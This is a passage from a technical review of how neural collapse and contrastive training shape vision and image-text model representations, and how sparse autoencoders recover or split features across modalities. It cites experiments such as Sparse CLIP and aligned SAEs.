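The little variation that remains within a class can still distinguish its subclasses. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, its representations collapsed into five clusters. They then split each cluster in two with an unsupervised method and trained a linear classifier on the ten groups. This classifier reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels.

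The result held after 1,000 passes through the data, and for DenseNet as well as ResNet, but not for VGG. It also depended on how different the merged classes looked. When Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-100's official groups of similar classes, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, while buses and trains were separate from them. The network seems to keep distinctions that are prominent in the images, whether or not the labels depend on them.

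In the reverse experiment, they split each class at random into two labels. The representations first formed ten clusters that matched the real classes and only later began to separate by label. Zhao and colleagues saw the same order in their language models.

An ordinary SAE could easily miss the within-class structure that survives. If within-class variance is a thousandth of the between-class variance, a dictionary with one atom per class explains 99.9% of the total. Adding an atom that separates airplanes from dogs would then barely reduce the loss. Subtracting each image's class mean before training the SAE would remove this imbalance, much as Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction in language models.

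### Sparse autoencoders on trained classifiers

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained SAEs on the last layers of a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16. The ResNet was pretrained and then fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On average, one atom dominated each class. Weaker atoms responded to details, such as the surface of a golf ball or part of a golf club, and some to several classes. On CIFAR-100, classes shared atoms more often.

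Flovik tested the atoms by shrinking the classifier's weights on the neurons that an atom contributed to most. Suppressing the dominant "church" atom reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected other classes. Collapse predicts this result, so the test doesn't show that the atom represents anything beyond the label.

A weaker "tower" atom was active for churches and for tall, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing the atom lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, barely changed it on churches and slightly raised it on chain saws. The classifier therefore uses a visual property that is not a label. The network may have learned this property before it was fine-tuned on the ten classes, so it is unclear whether label training created it. Flovik also chose atoms by their average strength in each class, which tends to overlook atoms that distinguish images within a class.

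Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, avoid the problem of earlier training by following a small vision transformer as it trains from scratch. The model has 12 layers of 192 dimensions and learned to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes over 300 epochs, or passes through the data. They trained separate SAEs for different layers and epochs on the representations of the class token, a vector that gathers information from the whole image for the classifier. Each SAE has 960 atoms, with an average of 32 active per image.

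They counted an atom as class-specific if its normalised activation for the second-highest class was less than half that for the highest. The counts combine atoms from more than one layer:

| Epoch | Active atoms | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Class-specific atoms became much more common during training, as one would expect if the labels gradually shape the representation. Most of the increase in their share came in the first 100 epochs. At the end, two-thirds of the atoms were still not class-specific, and only 42 of these fitted a small group of related classes.

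The final share does not measure how far the network had collapsed. A dictionary of 960 atoms cannot have a separate atom for each of 1,000 classes, and each image activates 32 atoms, so most of these must represent something other than the label or only part of it. Järve and colleagues suspect that dictionary size explains a difference between their two datasets. Atoms in the later layers responded to many classes on ImageNet but were more selective on a version with ten broad classes, where the atoms that responded to many classes were mainly in the earlier layers. The training recipe also discourages collapse because it blends pairs of images and their labels, and the network reached only 72.6% accuracy.

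Features were located by comparing each atom's strengths across thousands of images with those of atoms from other layers and epochs. A feature "migrates" if its best match moves by more than one layer. Most migration happened early in training and went towards earlier layers, with an average shift of up to about 2.5 layers in the most affected cases. Movement towards later layers never involved more than 4% of features. The later layers settled first, and the early ones never became as stable. An SAE trained on a late layer is therefore less sensitive to when the network's training stopped than one trained on an early layer. These results come from one training run per dataset, and a poor match can mean that an SAE failed to find a feature that was still there.

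### Is neural collapse a kind of superposition?

Collapse and superposition both arrange vectors to interfere as little as possible, but researchers disagree about how much the two phenomena have in common. Ivanitskiy and colleagues regard them as distinct despite the similarities. In their theory of superposition, a representation combines several active features and the decoder has to recover all of them, whereas in the model of collapse each representation has one correct label. A collapsed network also often has more dimensions than classes, so it doesn't meet Elhage and colleagues' definition of superposition.

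The case for treating collapse as superposition is stronger when classes outnumber dimensions, because some class vectors then have to overlap. The resulting shapes also match, since the toy model's pentagon is the softmax code for five classes in two dimensions, and its two pairs of opposite vectors are the code for four classes.

The toy model's data also resemble class labels. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers five features that are each active 5% of the time. Exactly one is active for about 20% of inputs, and more than one for only about 2%. So most of the inputs that shape the pentagon have a single active feature, just as most classification images have a single label. The post also describes a toy model that develops superposition without a ReLU, because its loss counts only the output for one target feature. It compares this to taking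 a maximum at the end of the network, which filters out interference. A classifier does much the same when it picks the largest logit.

Collapse is superposition under Elhage and colleagues' definition only if there are more classes than dimensions. For an SAE, the number of features active at once matters more. If only one atom is ever active, overlap does little harm, and the hard cases for recovery, such as three directions that cancel when present in equal amounts, never arise.

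Classifiers that assign several labels to an image combine features. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) reports that images labelled both "bird" and "cat" collapse to a scaled average of the vector for "bird" alone and the vector for "cat" alone, so two class atoms are active at once. With enough labels per image and more classes than dimensions, an SAE would have to separate overlapping features, as it does in a language model.

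## How does contrastive training arrange features?

After neural collapse, a classifier's last layer encodes little more than an image's class. Contrastive training should preserve more, because the model has to match each image to its partner in a batch where other images may show the same kind of object. The partner is usually another view of the same image, such as a cropped and recoloured copy, but in CLIP it is the image's caption.

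### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive models use a loss called InfoNCE or a close variant. Let f(x) be the representation of an input, scaled to length 1. Let f(x⁺) be that of its partner and f(x₁⁻), …, f(x_M⁻) those of M unrelated inputs, the negatives. The loss for x is

−log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) / (exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)/τ)) ]

where τ is the temperature. This is the shared softmax formula, with the batch as the list of options. As M grows, the average loss, minus the constant log M, approaches

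−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E_x log E_{x⁻} exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)

where E stands for an average. The first term is lowest when partners have the same vector, and the second when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call these two properties alignment and uniformity, and prove that the loss optimises both in this limit.

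The push towards uniformity acts most strongly on the negatives most similar to the anchor. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the weight of each negative as proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ). At τ = 0.1, a negative with a cosine of 0.9 counts 55 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5. At τ = 0.5, it counts only 2.2 times as much. A low temperature therefore separates close neighbours well, but it also separates those that belong together, such as two photographs of the same breed of dog. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) calls this trade-off the uniformity-tolerance dilemma.

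### What an even spread leaves open

Suppose training spread embeddings perfectly uniformly over the unit sphere in 512 dimensions. The cosine between two random embeddings would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. No narrow cone or dominant direction would distort an SAE's loss, but there would also be no special directions for the SAE to recover, because a uniform distribution looks the same after any rotation. If one dictionary reconstructs the embeddings well, every rotated copy does too, so which one the SAE learns depends only on the random seed.

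Rotating all the vectors together also leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless because an SAE's dictionary can rotate with them. The atoms become arbitrary only when the cloud of vectors is itself symmetric.

An even spread of variance does not imply such symmetry. Take 512 perpendicular axes and build each vector from 8 of them, picked at random, with equal strengths and random signs. An SAE with 1,024 atoms, two per axis, can recover this code exactly. Yet the variance is the same in every direction, and the cosines again have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.044. Using only one axis per vector gives the same figures. The uniformity term does distinguish these clouds, because its exponential gives extra weight to rare pairs with a high cosine:

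| Cloud in 512 dimensions | Standard deviation of cosines | Uniformity term at τ = 0.1 | Recoverable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly uniform | 0.044 | 0.098 | none |
| 8 axes active per vector | 0.044 | 0.110 | 1,024 atoms |
| 1 axis active per vector | 0.044 | 3.11 | 1,024 atoms |

The loss strongly penalises the cloud with one active axis but barely penalises the one with eight. Increasing the average cosine between partners by just 0.0012 would offset the difference of 0.012. At this temperature, the push towards uniformity discourages extreme sparsity but is compatible with the moderate sparsity that SAEs usually assume. Lower temperatures widen the gap, while at τ = 1 all three values are about 0.001.

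### The discarded projection head

Many contrastive image models compute the loss on a later layer than the one people use after training. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which puts a small network called a projection head on top of the encoder. SimCLR computes the loss on the head's output and discards the head after training. In the paper's experiments, linear classifiers did over 10% better on the head's input than on its output. The paper conjectures that the head removes information that changes between views of the same image, such as an object's colour or orientation.

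*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) derives another effect from a model with two linear layers, the second of which is the projection head. Under the paper's assumptions, the two layers have the same singular values, so a feature that the first layer scales by γ has a scale of γ² after the second. Features with scales of 1 and 0.3 before the head have scales of 1 and 0.09 after it. If both vary equally in the input, the weaker one has 9% of the stronger one's variance before the head but less than 1% after it, so an SAE trained on squared error would be much more likely to miss it after the head. With nonlinear layers, some features can be present before the head and completely absent after it.

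The head may also help by acting as a filter. In *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on how much information the encoder's output carries about the labels of a later task. The bound rises as the head passes on less information, provided the encoder keeps what the contrastive task needs. This doesn't show that performance must suffer without a head, as they infer, because performance can be well above a lower bound. Their experiments are better evidence, since heads redesigned to pass on less information, some with sparse outputs, improved accuracy on three image datasets.

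CLIP's head is a single linear map, and users normally keep it. An SAE on CLIP's final output therefore uses the vectors that the loss shapes, whereas an SAE on a SimCLR encoder usually uses vectors from a few layers earlier.

### Dimensional collapse

Trained models can fall well short of uniformity. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet and examined the head's 128-dimensional output. The variance was almost zero along a number of directions, so the vectors occupied only part of the space. They attribute this dimensional collapse to two causes.

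The first appears even in a single linear layer with weights W. Gradient descent changes W at a rate of WX, where X is the weighted covariance of differences between images minus the weighted covariance of differences between views of the same image. In any direction where views of the same image differ more than separate images do, X is negative and the weights shrink exponentially. For example, if the random recolouring changes an image's brightness more than brightness varies across the collection, the layer stops representing brightness.

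The second cause requires at least two layers, but it does not require strong differences between views. Once the layers align, a direction's weight in one layer grows at a rate proportional to its current value times the square of the matching weight in the other layer. If both weights start at 0.1 for one direction and at 0.2 for another, and the directions are otherwise alike, the second direction's weights initially grow eight times as fast, so the first falls further behind. This analysis assumes linear layers and vectors of unrestricted length, so it gives only a rough explanation of real networks.

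When Jing and colleagues removed the head, the collapse occurred in the encoder's 2,048-dimensional output instead. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also reports that, in several methods, dimensions collapse after the head but not before it. A linear classifier on the encoder's output reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a two-layer head, 61.1% with a linear head and 51.5% without a head.

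Jing and colleagues also applied the loss to a fixed subset of the encoder's output coordinates, without a trainable head, and reached 62.7%. The remaining coordinates still carried useful information because skip connections copied it from an earlier layer. An SAE can therefore find features in coordinates to which the contrastive loss is not directly applied.

### Feature suppression and class collapse

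A model may also fail to learn a feature because another one already solves the matching task. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) explains why a low InfoNCE loss alone does not prevent this feature suppression. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it with images of handwritten digits that have an extra channel of random bits. Both views of an image have the same bits, and 15 bits can distinguish 32,768 images, so the model can match views without using the digits. Adding more bits made a linear classifier less accurate at identifying the digits from the representation.

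Larger representations reduced the problem, except with the most informative bits. In a version with CIFAR-100 photographs and one random bit, widening the network from 4 to 128 units raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 12% to 39%. Wider networks are generally more capable, so the larger representation may not account for the whole gain.

Their theory suggests that the loss is only partly responsible. In a linear model with more features than dimensions, some solutions with the lowest possible loss include the feature that determines the class. But of all the lowest-loss solutions, the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features with the most variance, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. A second theorem covers irrelevant features that differ for almost every image and are preserved by the random changes between views. These can suppress the class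 feature regardless of the number of dimensions, so the remedy is to choose views that disrupt them.

Supervised contrastive learning, which treats any two images with the same label as partners, has a corresponding failure called class collapse. Every solution with the lowest loss gives all training images of a class the same vector, as in neural collapse. New images of a class can still get different vectors, but of these solutions, the one with the smallest weights gives them the same vector too.

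Xue, Joshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in this way on CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups. A linear classifier's accuracy on the 100 original classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups did not fall. Adding an ordinary contrastive loss, which also separates images within a group, raised the final accuracy on the 100 classes from 26% to 41%.

### Which pairs reveal the underlying factors

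Contrastive learning can recover the hidden factors that generated the data if the paired views are well chosen. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) identifies a requirement called the diversity condition. For almost every input, any combination of factors that occurs in the data must also have some chance of occurring in the input's partner. The paper assumes that each input comes from a latent vector z, spread uniformly over a sphere, and that the probability of a partner z̃ is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). In the limit of many negatives, the best encoder then recovers z up to a rotation or reflection.

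Even this ideal result does not identify individual features. The latent vectors are uniformly distributed, so no axis stands out, and an SAE trained on a perfect copy of them could not find the original axes. Identifying those axes would require further structure in the data, such as sparsity.

Real views often leave some factors unchanged. A horizontal flip, for example, does not change an object's species. Zaliaduonis and colleagues split z into a part u that partners always share and a part v that varies, and prove that a distorted representation then has a lower loss than a perfect copy of z. Shrinking v slightly in a perfect copy and rescaling the vector to length 1 moves partners closer together, because they differ only in v. This lowers the loss in proportion to the amount of shrinking. The change also makes the representation less uniform, but this raises the loss only in proportion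 to the square of that amount, because uniformity was already at its optimum. A small enough change therefore lowers the loss overall.

An experiment tested this with latent vectors on a sphere in three dimensions and five ways of generating data from them. With full diversity, a linear map from a generic network's output explained at least 99% of the variance in the latent vectors in all five cases. When partners always shared the first coordinate, the figure fell to between 5% and 25% in four cases and to 72% in the fifth. Drawing the negatives from inputs that shared the same coordinate raised the four low figures to 60–65%. Encoders designed to invert the generating process reached 88% or more, but most of the solution was already built into them.

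The latent factors of real photographs are unknown, so the test on CIFAR-10 could only compare classification accuracy. A convolutional network was more accurate than a vision transformer, which was more accurate than a generic network. The gap between the convolutional and generic networks was larger when the views did not include cropping, which fits the idea that the architecture matters more when the views are less diverse.

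Their result requires factors to vary between views, but Jing and colleagues show that strongly varying factors disappear. Both results can hold if each factor varies somewhat between views, but less than it does between unrelated inputs.

### Contrastive tuning of sentence encoders

Text models offer a more direct test of whether the loss reduces anisotropy, because researchers can compare the same model before and after contrastive training. *On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2022) makes this comparison for two small encoders, MPNet and MiniLM, which other developers had tuned on more than a billion pairs of matching texts. On 1,359 test sentences, the average cosine between random tokens fell almost to zero in the output layer but fell less in the middle layers.

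A single coordinate also dominated the untuned MPNet, accounting for 55% of the similarity between occurrences of the same word in different sentences. After tuning, no coordinate accounted for more than 0.5%, and it took 209 of the 768 coordinates to make up half. In MiniLM, the largest share fell from 8% to 0.8%.

Tuning changed the data as well as the loss, so the before-and-after comparison does not isolate the objective. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that Rajaee and Pilehvar tuned language models on sentence similarity without a contrastive loss, and those models remained highly anisotropic. Contrastive tuning does not always reduce anisotropy, as E5-Mistral shows.

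Contrastive training also made the token vectors within a sentence much more similar. In the tuned MPNet's output layer, their average cosine similarity with the sentence's mean vector was 0.83, after subtracting the average cosine similarity between random tokens. The loss is computed from that mean, so training pushes the token vectors to jointly point in a direction that represents the sentence's meaning. An SAE trained on these vectors would probably find features of whole sentences more easily than features of individual words.

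### Why non-negative features settle on the axes

A contrastive loss leaves a model free to rotate its vectors, so there is no reason for an individual neuron to match a feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, remove this freedom by requiring every output to be zero or positive. Their argument uses a variant of InfoNCE called the spectral contrastive loss:

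−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

Minimizing the spectral loss amounts to factoring a matrix Ā, which has a row and a column for every possible view. Its entries are P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)), where P(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as partners. Let row x of F be √P(x) f(x). The squared error ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² then equals the spectral loss plus a constant. Rotating the features by any rotation R leaves this error unchanged, because (FR)(FR)ᵀ = FFᵀ.

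Suppose the data consist of two equally common kinds of image, and partners are always of the same kind. The loss is then lowest when the dot product is 2 within a kind and 0 between kinds. The vectors (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) achieve this, with one neuron per kind. Rotating them by 45° gives (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which achieve it too, but now both neurons respond to both kinds. Only the first solution has no negative entries. Two non-negative vectors can be perpendicular only if they have no active neuron in common, so when entries can't be negative, pushing unrelated inputs apart makes them activate different neurons, which also makes the representations sparse.

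Wang and colleagues prove that the non-negative solution is unique, apart from the order of the neurons, under three conditions. There must be as many dimensions as latent classes, partners must be drawn independently from the same latent class, and every latent class must include at least one input that belongs to no other class. The solution assigns one neuron to each latent class, so there is no superposition and no need for an SAE.

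The experiments used SimCLR with a ReLU added to its output and kept the InfoNCE loss, for which the exact equivalence does not hold. About 90% of the outputs were then zero for each image, compared with almost none in ordinary SimCLR. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a score for how much information each feature carries independently of the others rose from 0.69 to 3.87 for the top 100 features. Averaged over all features, the score barely changed (0.47 against 0.48), so the gain was concentrated in the most informative ones. Classification accuracy was 68.9% both with all 2,048 features and with only the 512 most active.

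The same idea can improve an SAE on an already trained model. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a non-negative contrastive loss to a TopK SAE's reconstruction loss and leaves the original model unchanged. With 4 to 16 active atoms, the codes preserved much of the performance of 2,048-dimensional representations, and fewer atoms stayed permanently inactive than in an ordinary SAE. The paper cites the uniqueness theorem as a guarantee that the features are meaningful, but its loss pairs each input only with itself. Every input is therefore its own latent class, and the theorem's unique solution would have a separate feature for each input.

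### Sparse CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, applied non-negativity at a much larger scale. They added a ReLU after CLIP's final projection and widened its output from 768 to 55,296 dimensions. They trained the model, which has a ViT-L/14 image encoder, from scratch for about six passes through 2.2 billion image-text pairs. On average, about 365 of its features (0.66%) are active at once. In a second version, Sparse+, 0.47% are active.

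Both versions were compared with an ordinary dense CLIP model, mainly on zero-shot classification. In this test, the model assigns each image the label whose text vector is closest to the image's vector, without having been trained on those labels.

| Measure (%) | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six test sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| The same average without ImageNet-A | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
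| Fine-grained zero-shot accuracy, average of six test sets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Naming the object in a marked box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption, first attempt | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image, first attempt | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity therefore did almost no harm to classification, though the half-point gain comes entirely from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. The wider projection also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether this explains some of the performance. Retrieval became worse, especially in the sparser model. The researchers suspect this is because the sparse models concentrate on an image's main subject, while the captions in the retrieval test usually mention several subjects.

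In smaller experiments with 15 million pairs, adding the ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and widening the output helped only with the ReLU in place. Imposing sparsity with TopK or an ℓ₁ penalty worked less well than using the ReLU, possibly because both made the features very sparse from the start of training.

Lowering the maximum allowed value of CLIP's learned inverse temperature, 1/τ, which multiplies the cosines, also made the features sparser. Qin and colleagues have no full explanation. One possibility is that with a smaller multiplier, the model can make unrelated pairs less likely only by reducing their cosines further, which for non-negative vectors means sharing fewer active features.

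Clarity measures the average similarity between images that activate the same feature. On ImageNet, it was 0.549 for Sparse CLIP and 0.559 for Sparse+, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two published SAEs on ordinary CLIP models and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Sparse CLIP also used 88% of its features, while the SAEs used less than half of their atoms.

This comparison of built-in sparsity with SAEs is not controlled, because one of the SAEs was trained on an earlier layer of a smaller CLIP model, and Qin and colleagues did not train one on their own dense baseline. Clarity also relies on the original CLIP to judge which images are similar, and it measures whether a feature is coherent rather than whether dense CLIP uses it.

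Most Sparse+ features respond to both images and text, unlike those of an earlier SAE on CLIP's shared space, where the modality gap separates images from text. Qin and colleagues could therefore label a feature by finding the words that activate it most. Most features responded to both after 1% of training, but their meanings could still change. One feature responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

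They also tested the features causally by connecting Sparse+ to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asking it to name the main subject of 50,000 photographs. For each photograph, they set the strongest features of the correct label to zero and raised those of a randomly chosen label. This shifted the answers away from the correct label and towards the random one. Changing one or two features worked best, since raising many features strongly often made the answers abnormally long.

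## Why do dictionaries for image-text models split by modality?

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on image-text embeddings mostly learn separate atoms for images and text. This is surprising because CLIP's training pulls a photograph of a dog towards the caption "a dog", so one would expect a single "dog" atom that fires for both. For each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, the team trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They gave each atom a modality score, from 0 if it fires only for text to 1 if it fires only for images. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Some atoms scored near 0.5, but single-modality atoms accounted for nearly all of the total activation.

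The finding holds across training runs. Across five SAEs trained on SigLIP2 from different seeds, matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.16, but the 512 most active atoms, which account for 99% of the activation, reached 0.92. Changing the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image changed how many atoms of each kind the SAE learned, but not which ones were strongest.

### The modality gap

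Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on images and captions from the web. Every embedding has length 1, and the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.72 in the smaller of the two CLIP models and 1.08 in SigLIP2. CLIP still picked the right partner out of 256 candidates 97% of the time.

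Dhimoïla and colleagues summarise three explanations from earlier work for the gap between image and text embeddings. The first is the cone effect, in which each encoder's outputs occupy a narrow cone, so two separate encoders start training in different cones. The second is that the dynamics of the contrastive loss produce the gap or keep it open. The third is mismatched training pairs, in which the caption does not describe the image.

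The loss does little to close an existing gap. Suppose every image vector has a component of 0.36 along some axis and every text vector has −0.36, which puts the averages 0.72 apart. This lowers every image-text dot product by 0.13, whether or not the pair matches, so the shift cancels in the softmax. Because the vectors have fixed length, the other directions can also contribute 13% less to each dot product, but CLIP can compensate by raising its learned inverse temperature by 15%, unless the temperature parameter is already at its maximum. The explanations are therefore compatible, since different starting cones could open a gap that the loss then leaves in place.

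However, a constant gap doesn't explain why "dog" needs two atoms, because an SAE could represent the gap with one extra atom per modality and still use the same "dog" atom for images and text.

### How a cut-off can split a shared feature

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether single-modality atoms point along the direction that separates images from text. They used each atom's direction to classify embeddings as image or text. The most active atoms often classified well, but many others did hardly better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. So an atom can fire for only one modality even though its direction barely separates the two.

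They attribute this to the SAE's cut-off. Suppose images have a component of 0.36 along the modality axis and text has −0.36, and a photograph of a surfboard and its caption both have 0.3 along a "surfboard" direction. An atom that points mostly along "surfboard", with a cosine of 0.2 to the modality axis, scores about 0.37 for the photograph and 0.22 for the caption. With a cut-off of 0.3, it fires only for the photograph. A second atom, with a cosine of −0.2 to the modality axis, fires only for the caption. The cosine between the two atoms is 0.92.

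The bridge score identifies partner atoms across modalities by multiplying how strongly two atoms fire together on matching image-text pairs by the cosine similarity between them. For example, a visual "surfboards" atom had high scores with a cluster of text atoms for related descriptions.

In this example, the model has one surfboard feature and the SAE splits it into two atoms. But the model might itself store surfboards in two directions, and then two atoms would be correct.

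### An unsplit dictionary always exists

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that aligned embeddings never force a complete split. They assume that the two embeddings in each of n matching pairs have a dot product above some positive number c. They also assume that a dictionary of p atoms rebuilds every embedding from at most K atoms with non-negative strengths, and that no image ever shares an atom with a text. The proof has four steps:

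1. The dot product of an image x and its caption y is a sum over all pairs of an active image atom and an active text atom. Each term is the product of their strengths and their cosine. The sum is positive, so some image atom w and some text atom v have a positive cosine.
2. Divide v into a part along w and a perpendicular remainder, and add the remainder to the dictionary as a new atom.
3. Rewrite y with w and the new atom in place of v. The code of x stays the same, and both codes now use w.
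4. Repeat this for every other pair.

For example, if w is (1, 0) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then v is 0.8 times w plus 0.6 times the new atom (0, 1).

The new dictionary has up to p + n atoms, and each code has up to K + 1 active ones. The paper's main image-text training set has about three million pairs, so the new dictionary could have about three million atoms, compared with 8,192 in the SAEs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a shared dictionary of practical size exists. The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. If each code has 32 equally strong atoms, the theorem guarantees only that the dot product of two matching codes is at least c/1,024.

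Real dictionaries are also less split than the theorem assumes. In a test on COCO, 65% of a standard SAE's atoms fired at least once for each modality. This is compatible with the modality scores, which count an atom as image-only if it fires thousands of times for images and once for text.

The group-sparse autoencoder encourages a matching image and text to use the same atoms by adding a penalty, Σᵢ √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²), where a and b are their codes. If each code has one active atom at strength 1, the penalty is 2 when the atoms differ and 1.41 when they are the same. The full version also disables the same random atoms for both members of a pair during training. On COCO, it raised the proportion of atoms that fire for both modalities to 84%. In the main experiment, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, computed from the codes alone, rose from 30% to 37%. The original CLIP embeddings reach 69%, so the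 codes lose nearly half of that accuracy.

### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a shared concept has the same average squared activation, or energy, in the codes for images as in those for text. They call this the Iso-Energy assumption. Their aligned SAE is based on matching pursuit, with a small added reward for similarity between the codes of matched image-text pairs. Training therefore requires matched data, even though the assumption concerns only averages.

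They first tested the method on synthetic embeddings that imitate the similarities found in CLIP. In one version, each shared concept has nearly the same direction in both modalities (cosine 0.999). In the other, its image and text directions differ substantially, so two separate atoms are correct. Matching accuracy is the average similarity between the activation patterns of the learned atoms and those of the true atoms. The distance measures how far the learned directions are from the true ones.

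| Synthetic data | Matching accuracy, standard SAE | Matching accuracy, aligned SAE | Distance, standard SAE | Distance, aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly shared atoms | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.396 | 0.184 |
| No shared atoms | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.197 | 0.185 |

When the data contained shared atoms, the standard SAE learned single-modality atoms that did not exist in the data. Every SAE explained at least 99% of the variance, so the error could not be detected from reconstruction quality. This is the clearest evidence that the dictionary method can create a split by itself. The alignment reward did not produce false shared atoms when the data had none, but 0.52 is still far from full recovery. The standard SAE here uses matching pursuit, so the test doesn't show that a TopK SAE would fail in the same way.

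### What shared and single-modality atoms carry

They then trained both kinds of SAE on a million embeddings from each of six models. The two kinds reconstructed the embeddings almost equally well. To find out which atoms connect images with their captions, they compared the total bridge score of pairs that include at least one shared atom with the total for pairs of single-modality atoms. The table gives these totals as shares. Its last two columns show the effect of removing all single-modality atoms from the aligned SAE's reconstructions.

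| Model | Alignment involving shared atoms, standard → aligned SAE | Distance between averages, before → after removal | Correct partner found, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 25% → 81% | 0.72 → 0.04 | 88% → 76% |
| CLIP, large | 61% → 80% | 0.71 → 0.05 | 91% → 89% |
| OpenCLIP, small | 80% → 94% | 0.52 → 0.06 | 95% → 93% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 90% → 94% | 0.63 → 0.07 | 96% → 96% |
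| SigLIP | 58% → 69% | 0.97 → 0.03 | 91% → 90% |
| SigLIP2 | 42% → 60% | 1.08 → 0.05 | 31% → 31% |

Shared atoms account for between 60% and 94% of the alignment signal, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it attributes the entire signal to them. The split also varies between models. In the large OpenCLIP, the standard SAE's shared atoms already accounted for 90% of the signal.

The share also varies with the SAE's settings. For the small CLIP, a BatchTopK SAE with no alignment reward reached 49% with eight times as many atoms as dimensions and 20 active atoms. With 64 times as many atoms as dimensions and 50 active, it reached 73%, the same as the aligned SAE in that setting. Plain matching pursuit had the lowest share in both settings, although *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that matching pursuit's atoms divide their activity more evenly between images and text than those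 of other SAEs.

The shared atoms in the aligned SAE represent concepts such as colours, objects and actions, and most have moderate energy. A handful of single-modality atoms have very high energy. The text atoms in this group are nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. No two are active together, but nearly every text activates one, so together they act like a constant offset. The high-energy image atoms behave the same way. Weaker single-modality atoms respond to details such as bad cropping in images or lists of names in text.

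### Removing the single-modality atoms

Removing these atoms almost eliminated the distance between the average image and the average text. The Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distributions, fell by only 25% to 48%. Some of the remaining distance may come from sampling, because even two finite samples from the same distribution are some distance apart.

Removal had little effect on performance for five of the six models on the web data, but the small CLIP lost 12 percentage points. On COCO, the average loss was 5 points. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.7 points on average. All these changes are measured from the SAE's reconstructions, which had already lost much of the original embeddings' performance. For example, the small CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 60% with the original embeddings, 35% after reconstruction and 34% after removal.

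Subtracting each modality's mean from its embeddings removed the distance between the means even more completely and improved retrieval by 1 point on average. But in the small CLIP, the Wasserstein distance stayed at about 0.68. The gap is therefore more than a constant offset, and some of the single-modality atoms represent the rest of it.

The separation also helps with editing. To search for a blue version of a red dress, one can add the embedding of a text such as "is not red but blue" to that of the photograph. The sum is normally unlike a real image embedding, and a simple test distinguished the two with 86% to 99% accuracy. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the text's shared atoms, the test's accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% (chance is 50%), and retrieval improved by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

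### The same concept in two directions

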